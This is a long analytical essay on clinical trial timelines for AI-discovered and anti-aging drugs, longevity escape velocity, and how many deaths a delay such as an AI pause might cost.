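AI-discovered drugs do better than others in Phase 1 and about the same in Phase 2. A Boston Consulting Group analysis, described in ProMarket, covered about two dozen such drugs that had reached trials. Between 80% and 90% passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically, but only about 40% passed Phase 2, which is typical. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a similar pattern at small companies, with a 75% success rate in Phase 1 and no advantage in Phase 2. Too few AI-discovered drugs have finished Phase 3 to judge their success rate there.

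A review of cancer drugs, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. Even the Phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most of these drugs act on well-known biology, where safety problems are less likely.

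If AI raised the Phase 1 rate from 47% to 85% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 12%. That would nearly double the number of new drugs, but no individual drug would arrive sooner. The higher rate would still help with aging, because developers can test many candidates at once. For a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, they would need about 33 candidates at a 6.7% success rate, but only 18 at 12%. These figures assume that candidates fail independently, but drugs based on the same mistaken theory of aging would tend to fail together.

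### Rentosertib, from discovery to Phase 3

The development of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, illustrates which stages of drug development take the most time. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019 and had a molecule ready for preclinical testing about 18 months later. This stage normally takes two and a half to four years, so AI saved roughly one to two and a half years. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then showed that the drug was safe enough for further testing.

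The Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, gave 71 people at 22 Chinese hospitals and clinics either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. When announcing the next trial in July, Insilico Medicine (2026) said that patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the disease. But each of the four groups had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

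Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in Phase 3. According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the company expects to enroll the last of 320 patients in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030. Each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks, but recruiting them all takes 26 months, because each of the roughly 50 sites adds only about one patient every four months.

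Going from target to approval would take almost 11 years, and the 18 months of AI-led discovery are about a seventh of that. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if discovery had been instant, patients would still have waited more than nine years.

### Why aging is harder to test

Zhavoronkov ultimately wants to treat aging itself, and calls lung fibrosis a "gateway" to that. His company started with a disease partly because regulators approve drugs for diseases. At a meeting in May 2026, FDA officials and researchers discussed how a company might get a drug approved for aging. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, the nonprofit that organised the meeting, summarised it in *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026). According to the summary, no drug has been approved for aging, and the FDA does not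 accept any biological marker of aging as a substitute for evidence of better health or longer life.

Eric Morgen, a co-founder of the longevity company BioAge Labs, told the meeting that winning approval for one disease after another takes so long that a company would capture little of the value of a drug that slows aging. A single trial in healthy older people would measure the drug's value more directly, but very few of them die or fall ill in any one year, so the trial would have to be very large or very long.

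The Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial was supposed to show how to test a drug against aging. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug, and interest in it came partly from a study in which diabetics taking it seemed to outlive people without diabetes. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* calls that study flawed. TAME would follow 3,000 older people for five years and measure whether metformin delays heart disease, cancer, cognitive decline and death, according to Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022). Counting these diseases as well as deaths gives researchers more events to compare than counting deaths alone.

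The FDA discussed the plan for the TAME trial of metformin with the researchers in 2015 and, to many people's surprise, agreed to it. Money has been the bigger obstacle. Metformin is off patent, so no company stands to profit much from the result, and the trial was still short of funding when Fight Aging! published *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded*. In 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation still referred to the trial as "previously proposed". If it had started in 2016, it could have finished in the early 2020s.

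### How many deaths a trial needs

The size of a trial that counts deaths depends mostly on how well the drug works. Let HR, the hazard ratio, be the treated group's mortality rate divided by the control group's, so a drug that cuts mortality by 20% has an HR of 0.8. With two groups of equal size, the number of deaths needed is about

deaths = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the role of chance. If D people die in total, the typical random error in ln HR is about 2/√D. Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the true value of ln HR has to be at least 2.8 times the random error. Setting ln HR equal to 2.8 × 2/√D, ignoring its sign, and solving for D gives the formula.

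For an HR of 0.8, (ln HR)² is 0.0498, so the trial needs about 630 deaths. For an HR of 0.5, it needs only 65. The table converts deaths into the number of participants needed, assuming that 2% of the control group die each year, which is typical around age 70 in a rich country.

| Cut in mortality | Deaths needed | People needed for a five-year trial | People needed for a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
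| 10% | 2,800 | 31,000 | 149,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 7,300 | 35,000 |
| 30% | 250 | 3,000 | 14,500 |
| 50% | 65 | 900 | 4,400 |

TAME's 3,000 participants would therefore be enough to detect a 30% cut in deaths. Most people expect a much smaller cut from metformin, which is another reason to count diseases as well as deaths.

The table supports a common reply to worries about slow trials, that the benefit of a very effective treatment would show up quickly. A trial of 7,300 people would need five years to detect a 20% cut in mortality. If the drug halved mortality from the first day, about 110 participants would die each year, and the trial would reach the 65 deaths it needed in seven months. David Allison, an obesity and aging researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, argued for such large, short trials at the May meeting. In his laboratory's work with rodents, counting deaths in very large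 groups over a short period gave results that matched those of full lifespan studies well.

But a drug can slow aging a lot and still prevent few deaths in a short trial. An adult's mortality rate roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose a drug stops 70-year-olds from aging but doesn't reverse the aging that has already happened. Their mortality rate stays at 2% a year, while the control group's rises to about 3% after five years. Over those five years the drug prevents only about 20% of deaths, so detecting its effect takes a trial with roughly 630 deaths. A drug that halves the pace of aging prevents about 11% of deaths and needs a trial with around 2,400.

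Reversing aging is much easier to detect than slowing or stopping it. A treatment that gave 70-year-olds the mortality of 62-year-olds would halve their death rate at once. The argument that strong drugs need only short trials therefore works for rejuvenation, but not for drugs that only slow or stop further aging.

### Side effects that appear late

A short trial can show that a drug saves lives this year, but not whether it is safe to take for decades. Phase 3 trials are large and long partly to find harms that smaller, shorter ones miss. In a 900-person trial, 450 people take the drug. If it kills one person in 1,000 through a rare reaction, the trial has only about a 36% chance of including even one such death, and researchers might not recognise that the drug caused it.

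Harms that take years to develop are harder to detect, because adding participants to a short trial doesn't reveal them. Suppose a treatment halves mortality from 2% to 1% a year, but after three years it causes cancers that kill 10% of the people who took it. A one-year trial would show the benefit and none of the cancers. By the fourth year, the treatment would have saved about three people in every 100 and begun to kill ten. This is a realistic worry for partial reprogramming, given its risk of tumours.

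How long approval should wait for safety data depends on the patient's age. At 80, about 5% of people die each year, so a drug that halves mortality would save 2.5% of them a year. Making them wait four more years would lead to about one in ten of them dying, and only a very harmful late side effect would justify that. A healthy 30-year-old has perhaps a 0.1% chance of dying each year, so the same drug would save one in 2,000 a year, and a rare fatal reaction could easily outweigh the benefit. Sandra Kweder, a former FDA official, told the May meeting that "well-tolerated" is not good enough for a drug that healthy people might take for life.

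Regulators could reasonably approve a treatment for the very old first and extend it to younger people as evidence accumulates. Since most deaths occur among the old, this would preserve much of the benefit of early approval.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of how fast testing can go. Moderna's vaccine went from design to authorisation in 11 months, though distribution took more than a year in much of the world.

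| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July 2020 | Phase 3 begins, eventually with about 30,000 people |
| 16 November 2020 | Moderna announces first results on effectiveness |
| 18 December 2020 | FDA authorises emergency use |

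Before COVID-19, scientists had studied related coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines for years, so they knew which part of the virus to target. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies planned each trial phase while the previous one was still running. Regulators reviewed data as they came in. The virus was also spreading so fast that infections accumulated within weeks, and researchers didn't need many cases because the vaccine's effect was so large. In the main analysis of Moderna's trial, 185 people in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group.

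Much of this could be repeated for aging. If governments paid for a trial of 30,000 people aged about 70, and the drug immediately halved mortality, the trial would reach 65 deaths in under two months.

Establishing long-term safety would be the main difficulty. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for a median of only two months of follow-up after the last dose, because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within weeks. Regulators could not assume the same of a treatment that permanently changes cells throughout the body. Even with the COVID-19 vaccines, doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, only after millions of people had received them.

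### Ways to shorten testing

An accepted marker of aging would let researchers measure a drug's effect without waiting for deaths. Bone density already plays this role for osteoporosis drugs. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is funding a programme called PROSPR that aims to measure the effects of aging treatments in three years instead of decades. In one PROSPR trial, at least 200 healthy people aged 60 to 65 will take an HIV drug candidate or a placebo for 48 weeks (Brown University, 2026). Only about two of them would normally die in that time, so the trial has to rely on measures such as mobility, memory and molecular markers.

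But a drug could improve a marker without extending life, so the FDA wants much stronger evidence for markers used to approve drugs than for those used only in research. Its officials are more open to measures of how well people walk, think or see, because improving these is a benefit in itself.

Choosing a poor outcome measure for a trial can waste years. Joan Mannick of Altos Labs, another longevity company, told the meeting that the failed trial of a rapamycin-like drug against respiratory illness had counted a broad set of symptoms, many of which didn't come from confirmed infections. That made the result hard to interpret.

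Validating markers is one of the more useful things researchers could do during a pause, because it could remove years of waiting later. The first drug that clearly extends human life would also help, since researchers could check which markers predicted its success and use those to test the next drug.

A more ambitious idea is to test drugs on simulated patients. A commenter on Piper's essay suggested that AGI might verify drugs so reliably without human trials that regulators would change their rules, or people would buy the drugs in countries that allowed it. Nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough for this, and researchers would need human data to check whether a simulation correctly predicts the effects of a new kind of treatment. Better tools have also failed to speed up drug development before. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin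 modeling*, a review of miniature organ models and computer simulations, says that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold in six decades, despite great scientific progress.

Simulating only the control group would be easier. If researchers knew exactly how many participants would have died without the drug, they could give it to everyone and would need about 160 deaths, instead of 630, to detect a 20% cut in deaths. But the prediction would have to be very accurate. People who volunteer for trials are often healthier than others of the same age, and if the model didn't account for this, a useless drug could seem to cut deaths by 20%. The metformin study shows the risk of comparing people without assigning the drug at random.

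Regulatory reform could help sooner. The Kitalys Institute, which promotes healthy aging, has drafted a law that would give provisional approval to drugs that address two or more age-related diseases, then require them to meet stricter standards in stages. This would suit treatments for the very old, as long as regulators withdrew drugs that later proved harmful. An FDA official also noted that existing international guidelines allow developers to collect less safety data for drugs with well-known safety records, which would help with metformin but not with drugs newly invented by an AI system.

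Trials could recruit patients faster without new science or new laws. If Insilico enrolled its 320 patients in six months instead of 26, rentosertib could reach the market in early 2029 instead of late 2030, with just as much evidence. Money and better organisation would achieve much of this speedup, and AI may help with the organisation.

With these changes, a powerful rejuvenation treatment might take three years: six months of early safety tests, a large two-year trial and six months of review. This optimistic estimate assumes no failures. A drug that only slows aging could easily take ten years or more, unless regulators accept a marker as evidence.

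### Before and after AGI

Bostrom points out that clinical trials would slow the medical gains from AI just short of AGI. Trials would also slow medicines developed after AGI, though his basic model leaves out this delay. A late side effect would take just as long to appear, however intelligent the drug's designer was.

A wait of about three years is arguably more plausible for treatments developed after AGI than for those developed before it. Systems just short of AGI might produce drugs that cut mortality by 10% or 20%, and detecting an effect that small takes a long or very large trial. Superintelligence might produce treatments that halve mortality within months, which shorter and smaller trials could detect. It might also predict side effects much better and run trials with fewer gaps. Testing and approval would still take some time.

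If superintelligence arrived in the late 2030s and testing took three years, about 240 million people would die during the tests. If testing took ten years, over 800 million would die. Some of these people might get experimental treatment early, but most would have to wait if governments kept today's rules. Another commenter on Piper's essay compared caution about AI to the ethics of medical trials, where people already accept that some patients will die waiting for a treatment because releasing it sooner would risk harming many more.

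## Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which treatment improves fast enough to add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, offsetting the year that has passed. A person may then never die of old age, even if no single treatment cures aging. For example, a treatment could keep a 75-year-old alive for ten more years, long enough to receive a better treatment, which could in turn keep them alive until the next one.

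If medicine can reach longevity escape velocity, an estimate of the deaths from an AI pause should start from the first treatment that keeps people alive long enough to benefit from the next one. That treatment could arrive decades before a cure for aging.

### Where the idea comes from

The writer Robert Anton Wilson described the idea of longevity escape velocity in a 1978 essay, *Next Stop, Immortality*. David Gobel, who co-founded the longevity charity Methuselah Foundation, later coined the name. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) turned the idea into a claim about death rates.

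De Grey was arguing with scientists who expected drugs to lengthen life by perhaps 30% at most. He replied that even 30% would give the first people treated another 20 years, during which researchers could develop a second generation of treatments. He compared aging to falling off a cliff with a jet engine, which only delays the landing if it is weak but overcomes gravity if it is strong and starts early enough.

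He also worked out how fast medicine would have to improve. At the ages when most people die, each year of age raises the mortality rate by about 10%. If medicine cut the rate at every age by 10% a year, he reasoned, progress would cancel out aging. He called this "actuarial escape velocity".

People calculate remaining life expectancy in two ways. *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases it on a person's risk of dying at a given time. A commenter on the sequel, *Aging research and population ethics*, wanted to make explicit that the calculation should use only current death rates, because including future treatments can give an infinite answer. Under either method, a single year of fast progress is not enough for longevity escape velocity, because the people it saves will die of aging later if progress then slows.

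### How fast mortality has to fall

An adult's mortality rate roughly doubles every eight years. If a treatment halves it and the person keeps aging at the normal speed, the rate returns to its old level about eight years later. Another treatment then has to halve it again to keep it from rising further.

Suppose a person's mortality rate starts at m, and medicine halves the rate at every age once every T years. After t years, the person's rate is

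m × 2^(t/8) × 2^(−t/T)

Here 2^(t/8) is the effect of aging and 2^(−t/T) is the effect of medicine. They cancel out when T is 8, so escape velocity requires medicine to halve mortality every eight years, a fall of 8.3% a year. De Grey's 10% is a little higher because he assumed that mortality doubles in just over seven years.

The next table starts from a mortality rate of 2% at age 70 and uses the doubling rule to get the rates at 50 and 90.

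| Age | Mortality rate | Years left with no new treatment | Years left after one halving | Years left if the rate never rises again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35% | 32 | 39 | 283 |
| 70 | 2% | 16 | 22 | 50 |
| 90 | 11% | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Halving the mortality rate once gives a person of any age the rate of someone eight years younger, but it adds less than eight years to life expectancy. The gain is about seven years at age 50, six at 70 and three at 90.

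Escape velocity also helps the young far more than the old. A 50-year-old whose mortality rate stopped rising could expect to live for centuries. A 90-year-old in the same position would still have an 11% chance of dying each year, and half of these 90-year-olds would die within about six years. To save most of them, treatment would have to lower their mortality rate quickly, not just hold it steady.

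If mortality at every age fell by de Grey's 10% a year forever, the same model implies that 83% of today's 50-year-olds would never die of aging, compared with 34% of 70-year-olds and 0.2% of 90-year-olds. De Grey also expected outcomes to differ sharply by age. He thought that people who only just reached the first treatments would probably live no more than 20 to 30 years longer than their parents, because they would spend many of those years frail. But he thought the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

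The doubling rule may slightly overstate how fast mortality rises among the very old. *Foundations of Gerophysics*, a report on a scientific meeting, says the risk of death rises exponentially with age and then more slowly late in life, although some researchers dispute the slowdown. If the slowdown is real, medicine would not have to improve quite as fast to hold a 90-year-old's mortality rate steady.

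Real treatments would also arrive in steps. Suppose the first one gives people the mortality rate of someone 20 years younger. A 70-year-old who takes it has an 83% chance of surviving until the next treatment if that arrives in 20 years, and a 60% chance if it arrives in 30. For a 90-year-old, the chances are 34% and 6%. A long pause after the first treatment could therefore lead to deaths among people who had already received it.

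### What a delay does to people of different ages

A delay does the most harm to people who would only just have lived long enough to receive the first treatment. To see who they are, suppose treatments halve mortality every four years from the day they begin, twice as fast as escape velocity requires. The table gives the chance that a person never dies of aging if treatments begin on time or a year late, ignoring other dangers such as accidents.

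| Age on the original date | Treatments on time | Treatments a year late | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.0% | 95.3% | 0.7 |
| 70 | 79.4% | 76.1% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 27.1% | 21.4% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 2.6% | 1.9 |

About half of the increased risk comes from the chance of dying during the additional year. The other half comes from starting treatment a year older, with a mortality rate about 9% higher. The loss is greatest at around age 86. It is smaller for 100-year-olds because few of them would have escaped aging even without the delay. There are many more people in their seventies than in their nineties, so a large share of those who lose their lives would be in their seventies and eighties.

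The total number of additional deaths is easier to estimate than the loss at each age. If the treatments would eventually end nearly all deaths from aging, and each one arrives a year late, D × H gives about one additional year's worth of deaths from aging. This holds even if the first treatment only halves mortality. The additional deaths are spread over the decades before the last treatment arrives.

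*A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* applies the same reasoning to the value of research. It multiplies 100,000 daily deaths from aging by 365 and concludes that bringing escape velocity forward by a year would save 36.5 million lives. The number of deaths depends on when escape velocity arrives, as the essay notes when it mentions population growth, although it also claims that none of its inputs do. If about 75 million people die in 2035, two thirds to five sixths of them from aging, a year's delay would lead to 50 to 63 million deaths.

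Suppose instead that the sequence stops after one treatment that halves mortality. Everyone who takes it still dies, usually of aging, a few years later than they otherwise would have. A year's delay deprives some people of those extra years, but it doesn't change how many people eventually die. An estimate that counts each of them as a life permanently saved therefore relies on escape velocity, even if that assumption is unstated.

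The same essay describes two ways medicine could fail to reach escape velocity. Research could be very slow, producing one new therapy every 30 years that adds five years of healthy life, a sixth of the necessary pace. Or it could run into obstacles so serious that people who took the early treatments die before the next ones are ready. Very slow research is somewhat unlikely, according to the essay, because scientists have a list of the main kinds of damage in an old body and are working on them in parallel. Parallel work helps only if enough of the projects succeed, and one of the essay's examples of advanced work, Unity Biotechnology's drug against senescent cells, later failed its arthritis trial in 2020.

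### The 2007 simulation and possible limits

Phoenix and de Grey (2007), in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*, tested the idea in a simulation. They assumed that the body's normal chemistry damages molecules and cells, that different kinds of damage interact, and that people decline as the damage builds up. They first checked that the model reproduced the ages at which people die in populations well protected from causes of death other than aging. Then they added treatments, most of which repair damage instead of slowing its build-up.

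In the simulation, a plausible rate of improvement was enough to extend life indefinitely, but only once the treatments passed a threshold of effectiveness. This supports de Grey's argument that the first treatments don't have to be perfect. But no existing treatment is known to have reached such a threshold in people, and a simulation can't show whether one will.

The match with real ages at death is also weak evidence that the model describes aging correctly. *Exponential increase in mortality with age is a generic property* presents simple systems that accumulate damage and whose ability to repair it declines steadily with age. Their mortality rises exponentially whatever the detailed pattern of damage and repair. *Foundations of Gerophysics* describes another model, from Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science, in which the removal of damage can't keep up when damage is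 high. This model also reproduces the rise in mortality. Models that predict the same mortality without treatment can still predict different effects from a treatment.

The random mutations that build up in people's cells may be especially hard to repair. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* estimates that the median lifespan would be 146 to 194 years if medicine eliminated every other form of aging. That would rule out living to 1,000, but the estimate assumes that nobody receives transplants and that no treatment reduces the build-up of mutations. De Grey's programme includes DNA mutations among the seven kinds of damage to repair, according to a 2006 profile in Life Extension Magazine. Even if the estimate is right, people would have several more decades in which researchers could look for a way around the limit.

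### Life expectancy so far

Life expectancy is rising much more slowly than escape velocity requires. The United Nations projects an increase of about four years between 2024 and 2054, or about 0.14 years per year. Under the doubling rule, that corresponds to halving mortality about every 60 years instead of every eight. The pace at older ages is probably even slower, because some of the gain comes from fewer child deaths.

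Progress can also stop for a while. Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) gives a World Health Organization estimate of global life expectancy of 73.3 years in 2023, still below the 73.4 years of 2019. Healthy life expectancy was 62.8 years, 0.4 years lower than in 2019.

Even in the best decades, life expectancy rose by much less than one year per calendar year. *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950* (Cardona and Bishai, 2018) found that the healthiest countries gained 4.8 years of life expectancy per decade in the 1950s, but only 2.4 in the 2000s.

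In the best-known sceptical paper, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) called radical life extension implausible in this century. They defined it as a gain of about 0.3 years per year, less than a third of escape velocity. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* summarises their results for Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently were expected to reach 100, and even in Hong Kong the shares were 12.8% and 4.4%.

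They also calculated how far mortality would have to fall to add one more year. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% reduction in mortality at all ages, close to de Grey's 10%. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require 20.3%, more than twice what the doubling rule implies. If these figures are right, the rule makes further gains look too easy in populations that already live very long.

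In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) also found a slowdown across birth cohorts in 23 rich countries, though mostly among the young. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give a gain of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. None of these cohorts is forecast to reach a life expectancy of 100.

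Some of the same methods underestimated the lifespans of people born between 1919 and 1938. For most methods, this error was too small to explain the whole slowdown. But the ages at which the slowdown occurred matter more for escape velocity. In Switzerland, over half of it came from children under five, because so few now die that their death rate has little room to fall. Slower improvement after age 60 accounted for only 5%, with gains at those ages falling from 0.11 years per cohort in the earlier period to 0.09 in the later one.

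Medicine has never been good at keeping old people alive, though it has not become much worse at it. If mortality fell twice as fast as forecast, improvements after age 60 would add 0.21 years per cohort. That would be a large change by historical standards, but still far too small to reach longevity escape velocity.

Longevity researchers mostly accept these figures but reject the conclusion. De Grey agreed that lifespans won't rise by more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against aging, but objected that the 2024 paper gave no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that past gains came from medicine that treated the diseases of old age but not aging itself, so an industry that tries to reverse aging should do much better over several decades. Olshansky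 partly agrees. TIME reports that he thinks going much further will take new strategies aimed at the biology of aging, and his paper describes its limits as "not brick walls".

Mortality has also fallen suddenly before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* describes large reductions in deaths from heart disease, which came after many people in the 1960s thought mortality had little further to fall because rich countries had nearly eliminated infectious diseases. Even those reductions, one of the great successes of modern medicine, didn't bring any country close to escape velocity.

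For estimating deaths from an AI pause, the historical trend is a good guide to what happens if nobody learns to treat aging. It is much less useful for predicting what happens if advanced AI finds a treatment, because nothing like that has happened before.

### Forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasts of when humans will reach escape velocity cluster in the 2030s, and most of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. The table also includes a forecast for mice and one about ordinary life expectancy, because we can check them.

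| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. Jay Olshansky | 1990 | Life expectancy is approaching a ceiling of about 85 | Roughly right so far |
| Aubrey de Grey | 2004 | Robust rejuvenation of mice within ten years, with enough funding | Not achieved |
| Aubrey de Grey | 2004 | Effective rejuvenation of humans at least 25 years away, possibly 100 | No such therapy yet, as forecast |
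| Ray Kurzweil | 2018 | Escape velocity in about 2028–2030 | Not yet due |
| Aubrey de Grey | 2021 | 50% chance of escape velocity by 2036 | Not yet due |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2024 | Escape velocity in 2029–2035 | Not yet due |
| George Church | 2025 | Would not be surprised by 2050 | Not yet due |

Olshansky's forecast has done better than its critics expected. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a release from his university, UIC, says that others predicted in 1990 that medicine would speed up the twentieth century's gains. The gains slowed instead. The life expectancies in his 2024 example, 88 for women and 82 for men, average 85. But *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that people have repeatedly lived past earlier proposed limits on human life.

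De Grey's forecast for mice was much more specific. He wanted researchers to take mice from a long-lived strain, begin treatment when they had lived two thirds of their normal lifespan, and triple the time they had left. Mice that normally live three years would start treatment at two and die at five, so a typical treated mouse would live about as long as the longest-lived laboratory mouse on record. He gave this a high probability within ten years if the field received perhaps $100 million a year.

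More than 20 years later, no treatment comes close. Even the reprogramming study by Rejuvenate Bio gave very old mice only a few more weeks. *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* (de Grey, 2025) still describes experiments on combinations of treatments and plans for the next ones. The forecast is hard to judge because it was conditional on funding, and more money might have brought faster progress. Still, it is the only one of his forecasts in the table whose deadline has passed, and it did not come true, which is a reason to doubt his dates for humans.

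Those dates have moved less than one might expect. According to the 2006 profile in Life Extension Magazine, he believed it might be possible within 30 years to rejuvenate a 50-year-old enough to live to 130. That would be 2036, the same year he gave in 2021. In a more recent interview, covered in Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years*, he expected the first therapies that add a few decades of healthy life to arrive in 12 to 15 years. According to the blog, it could take another 10 to 20 years to learn how much longer people live with any combination of new therapies. We might therefore pass escape velocity without knowing it, or wrongly think we had passed it.

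Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has widened his forecast and moved it later. In 2018 he expected escape velocity in 10 to 12 years (2028 to 2030), but in 2024 he gave a range that ended in 2035. His current range starts about two years from now, so reaching escape velocity near 2029 would require a dramatic change almost immediately.

Some scientists have become more optimistic. In 2004 de Grey criticised the geneticist David Sinclair for expecting drugs to add only about 30% to human lifespan. By 2023 Sinclair believed that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Steven Austad, a biologist who studies aging, bet Olshansky in 2000 that such a person was already alive. Someone born that year would turn 150 in 2150. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Austad said the 2024 paper hadn't changed his mind. He and Olshansky agree that he can win only if there is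 a breakthrough in treating aging, probably by the middle of the century.

An early date for escape velocity raises the estimated deaths from an AI pause only if the pause would delay that date. Kurzweil expects AI to help by simulating biology, so a pause could delay the date he predicts. De Grey's 2004 argument didn't rely on AI, and a pause would not delay treatments that biologists would produce just as soon without AI.

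## Which deaths would be prevented, and who would get treatment

Even very good treatments for aging would leave some causes of death in place, and they would save only the people who received them. The number of deaths they prevent each year is

prevented deaths = baseline deaths × preventable share × coverage

The preventable share is the fraction of baseline deaths among people who receive the new treatments that the treatments would prevent. Coverage is the fraction of people needing the treatments who get them. With a preventable share of 75% and coverage of 80%, the treatments would prevent 60% of baseline deaths.

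The share of deaths that treatment could prevent and the share of people who would get it are both likely to be higher in rich countries, so it is safer to multiply them country by country than to multiply two world averages. Suppose half of all deaths occur in countries where both shares are 90%, and half in countries where treatment could prevent 50% of deaths and would reach 30% of people. Treatment would prevent 81% of deaths in the first group and 15% in the second, or 48% overall. Multiplying the averages, 70% and 60%, gives only 42%.

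### Competing risks

People who escape one cause of death are still exposed to all the others. Demographers call these competing risks. An 80-year-old saved from cancer still has an 80-year-old's heart and brain. Scientific American's *How Anti-Aging Drugs Could Help Medicare* explains that if cancer were cured, more people would end up with heart failure or Alzheimer's disease.

The rule that mortality doubles every eight years gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a cure removes a share p of the mortality rate at every age, everyone gets the mortality rate of someone younger by

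8 × log₂(1 / (1 − p)) years

In the United States around 2000, cancer caused about 23% of deaths and heart disease about 30%.

| What a cure removes | Share of mortality | Equivalent years younger |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 23% | 3.0 |
| Heart disease | 30% | 4.1 |
| Both | 53% | 8.7 |
| Nine tenths of all mortality | 90% | 27 |

Demographers do this more carefully with a cause-deleted life table. They set the death rate from one cause to zero at every age, leave the other rates alone, and recalculate life expectancy. *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013), an official report, covers 33 causes. In these tables, eliminating heart disease adds almost four years to life expectancy at birth, and eliminating cancer adds more than three. Both results are close to those from the doubling rule.

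The three-year gain from curing cancer seems small for a disease that kills so many people because it is an average over everyone, including the large majority who would have died of something else. Scientific American quotes Google's Larry Page as being amazed by the figure. If 23% of people would have died of cancer, each of them gains about 13 years. A year's delay to a cancer cure would therefore mean that about 11 million people worldwide die roughly a decade earlier than they otherwise would have, rather than centuries earlier.

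Curing both cancer and heart disease adds more years of life than the two separate gains combined, because people saved from one can no longer die of the other. A book chapter on InformIT, a publisher's website, gives the example of an American woman aged 50 in 1990, who could expect to live 31 more years. Curing cancer would raise that to 34, and curing heart disease as well would raise it to 39. The chapter puts the figure at 47 if stroke and diabetes were cured too, which looks too high. Those two diseases caused about 9% of American deaths in 1990, so under the doubling rule curing them should add about three years, not eight.

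Cause-deleted life tables also assume that removing one disease leaves the risk from the others unchanged. *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* points out that body weight, smoking and diet affect both breast cancer and heart disease. If people avoid cancer by giving up smoking, they will also have fewer heart attacks, so the table will understate the gain. The table may overstate the gain if doctors cure cancer in people who still smoke, because those survivors may die sooner than average. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which uses the method for ten Latin American countries, calls the results a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast.

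### Treating aging instead of diseases

Adding up cures for separate diseases doesn't lead to very long lives. As Olshansky recounts in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he and his colleagues calculated around 1990 that eliminating cancer, cardiovascular disease and diabetes together would raise life expectancy at birth to only about 90 years. The remaining causes of death also become more common with age, and he compares treating diseases one at a time to a game of whack-a-mole.

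A treatment for aging would lower the risk of many diseases at once. In *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013) compared slowing aging with reducing single diseases in a simulation of older Americans. In one scenario, new cases of cancer fell gradually by 25% between 2010 and 2030, and in another, new cases of heart disease fell by the same amount. In the last scenario, people aged more slowly, so that by 2030 an 80-year-old's chances of dying or developing a major disease were roughly a third lower.

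| Scenario | Years left at age 51 in 2030 | Extra people aged 65 or over in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.8 | – |
| 25% less cancer | 36.9 | 0.8% |
| 25% less heart disease | 36.6 | 2.0% |
| Slower aging | 38.0 | 6.9% |

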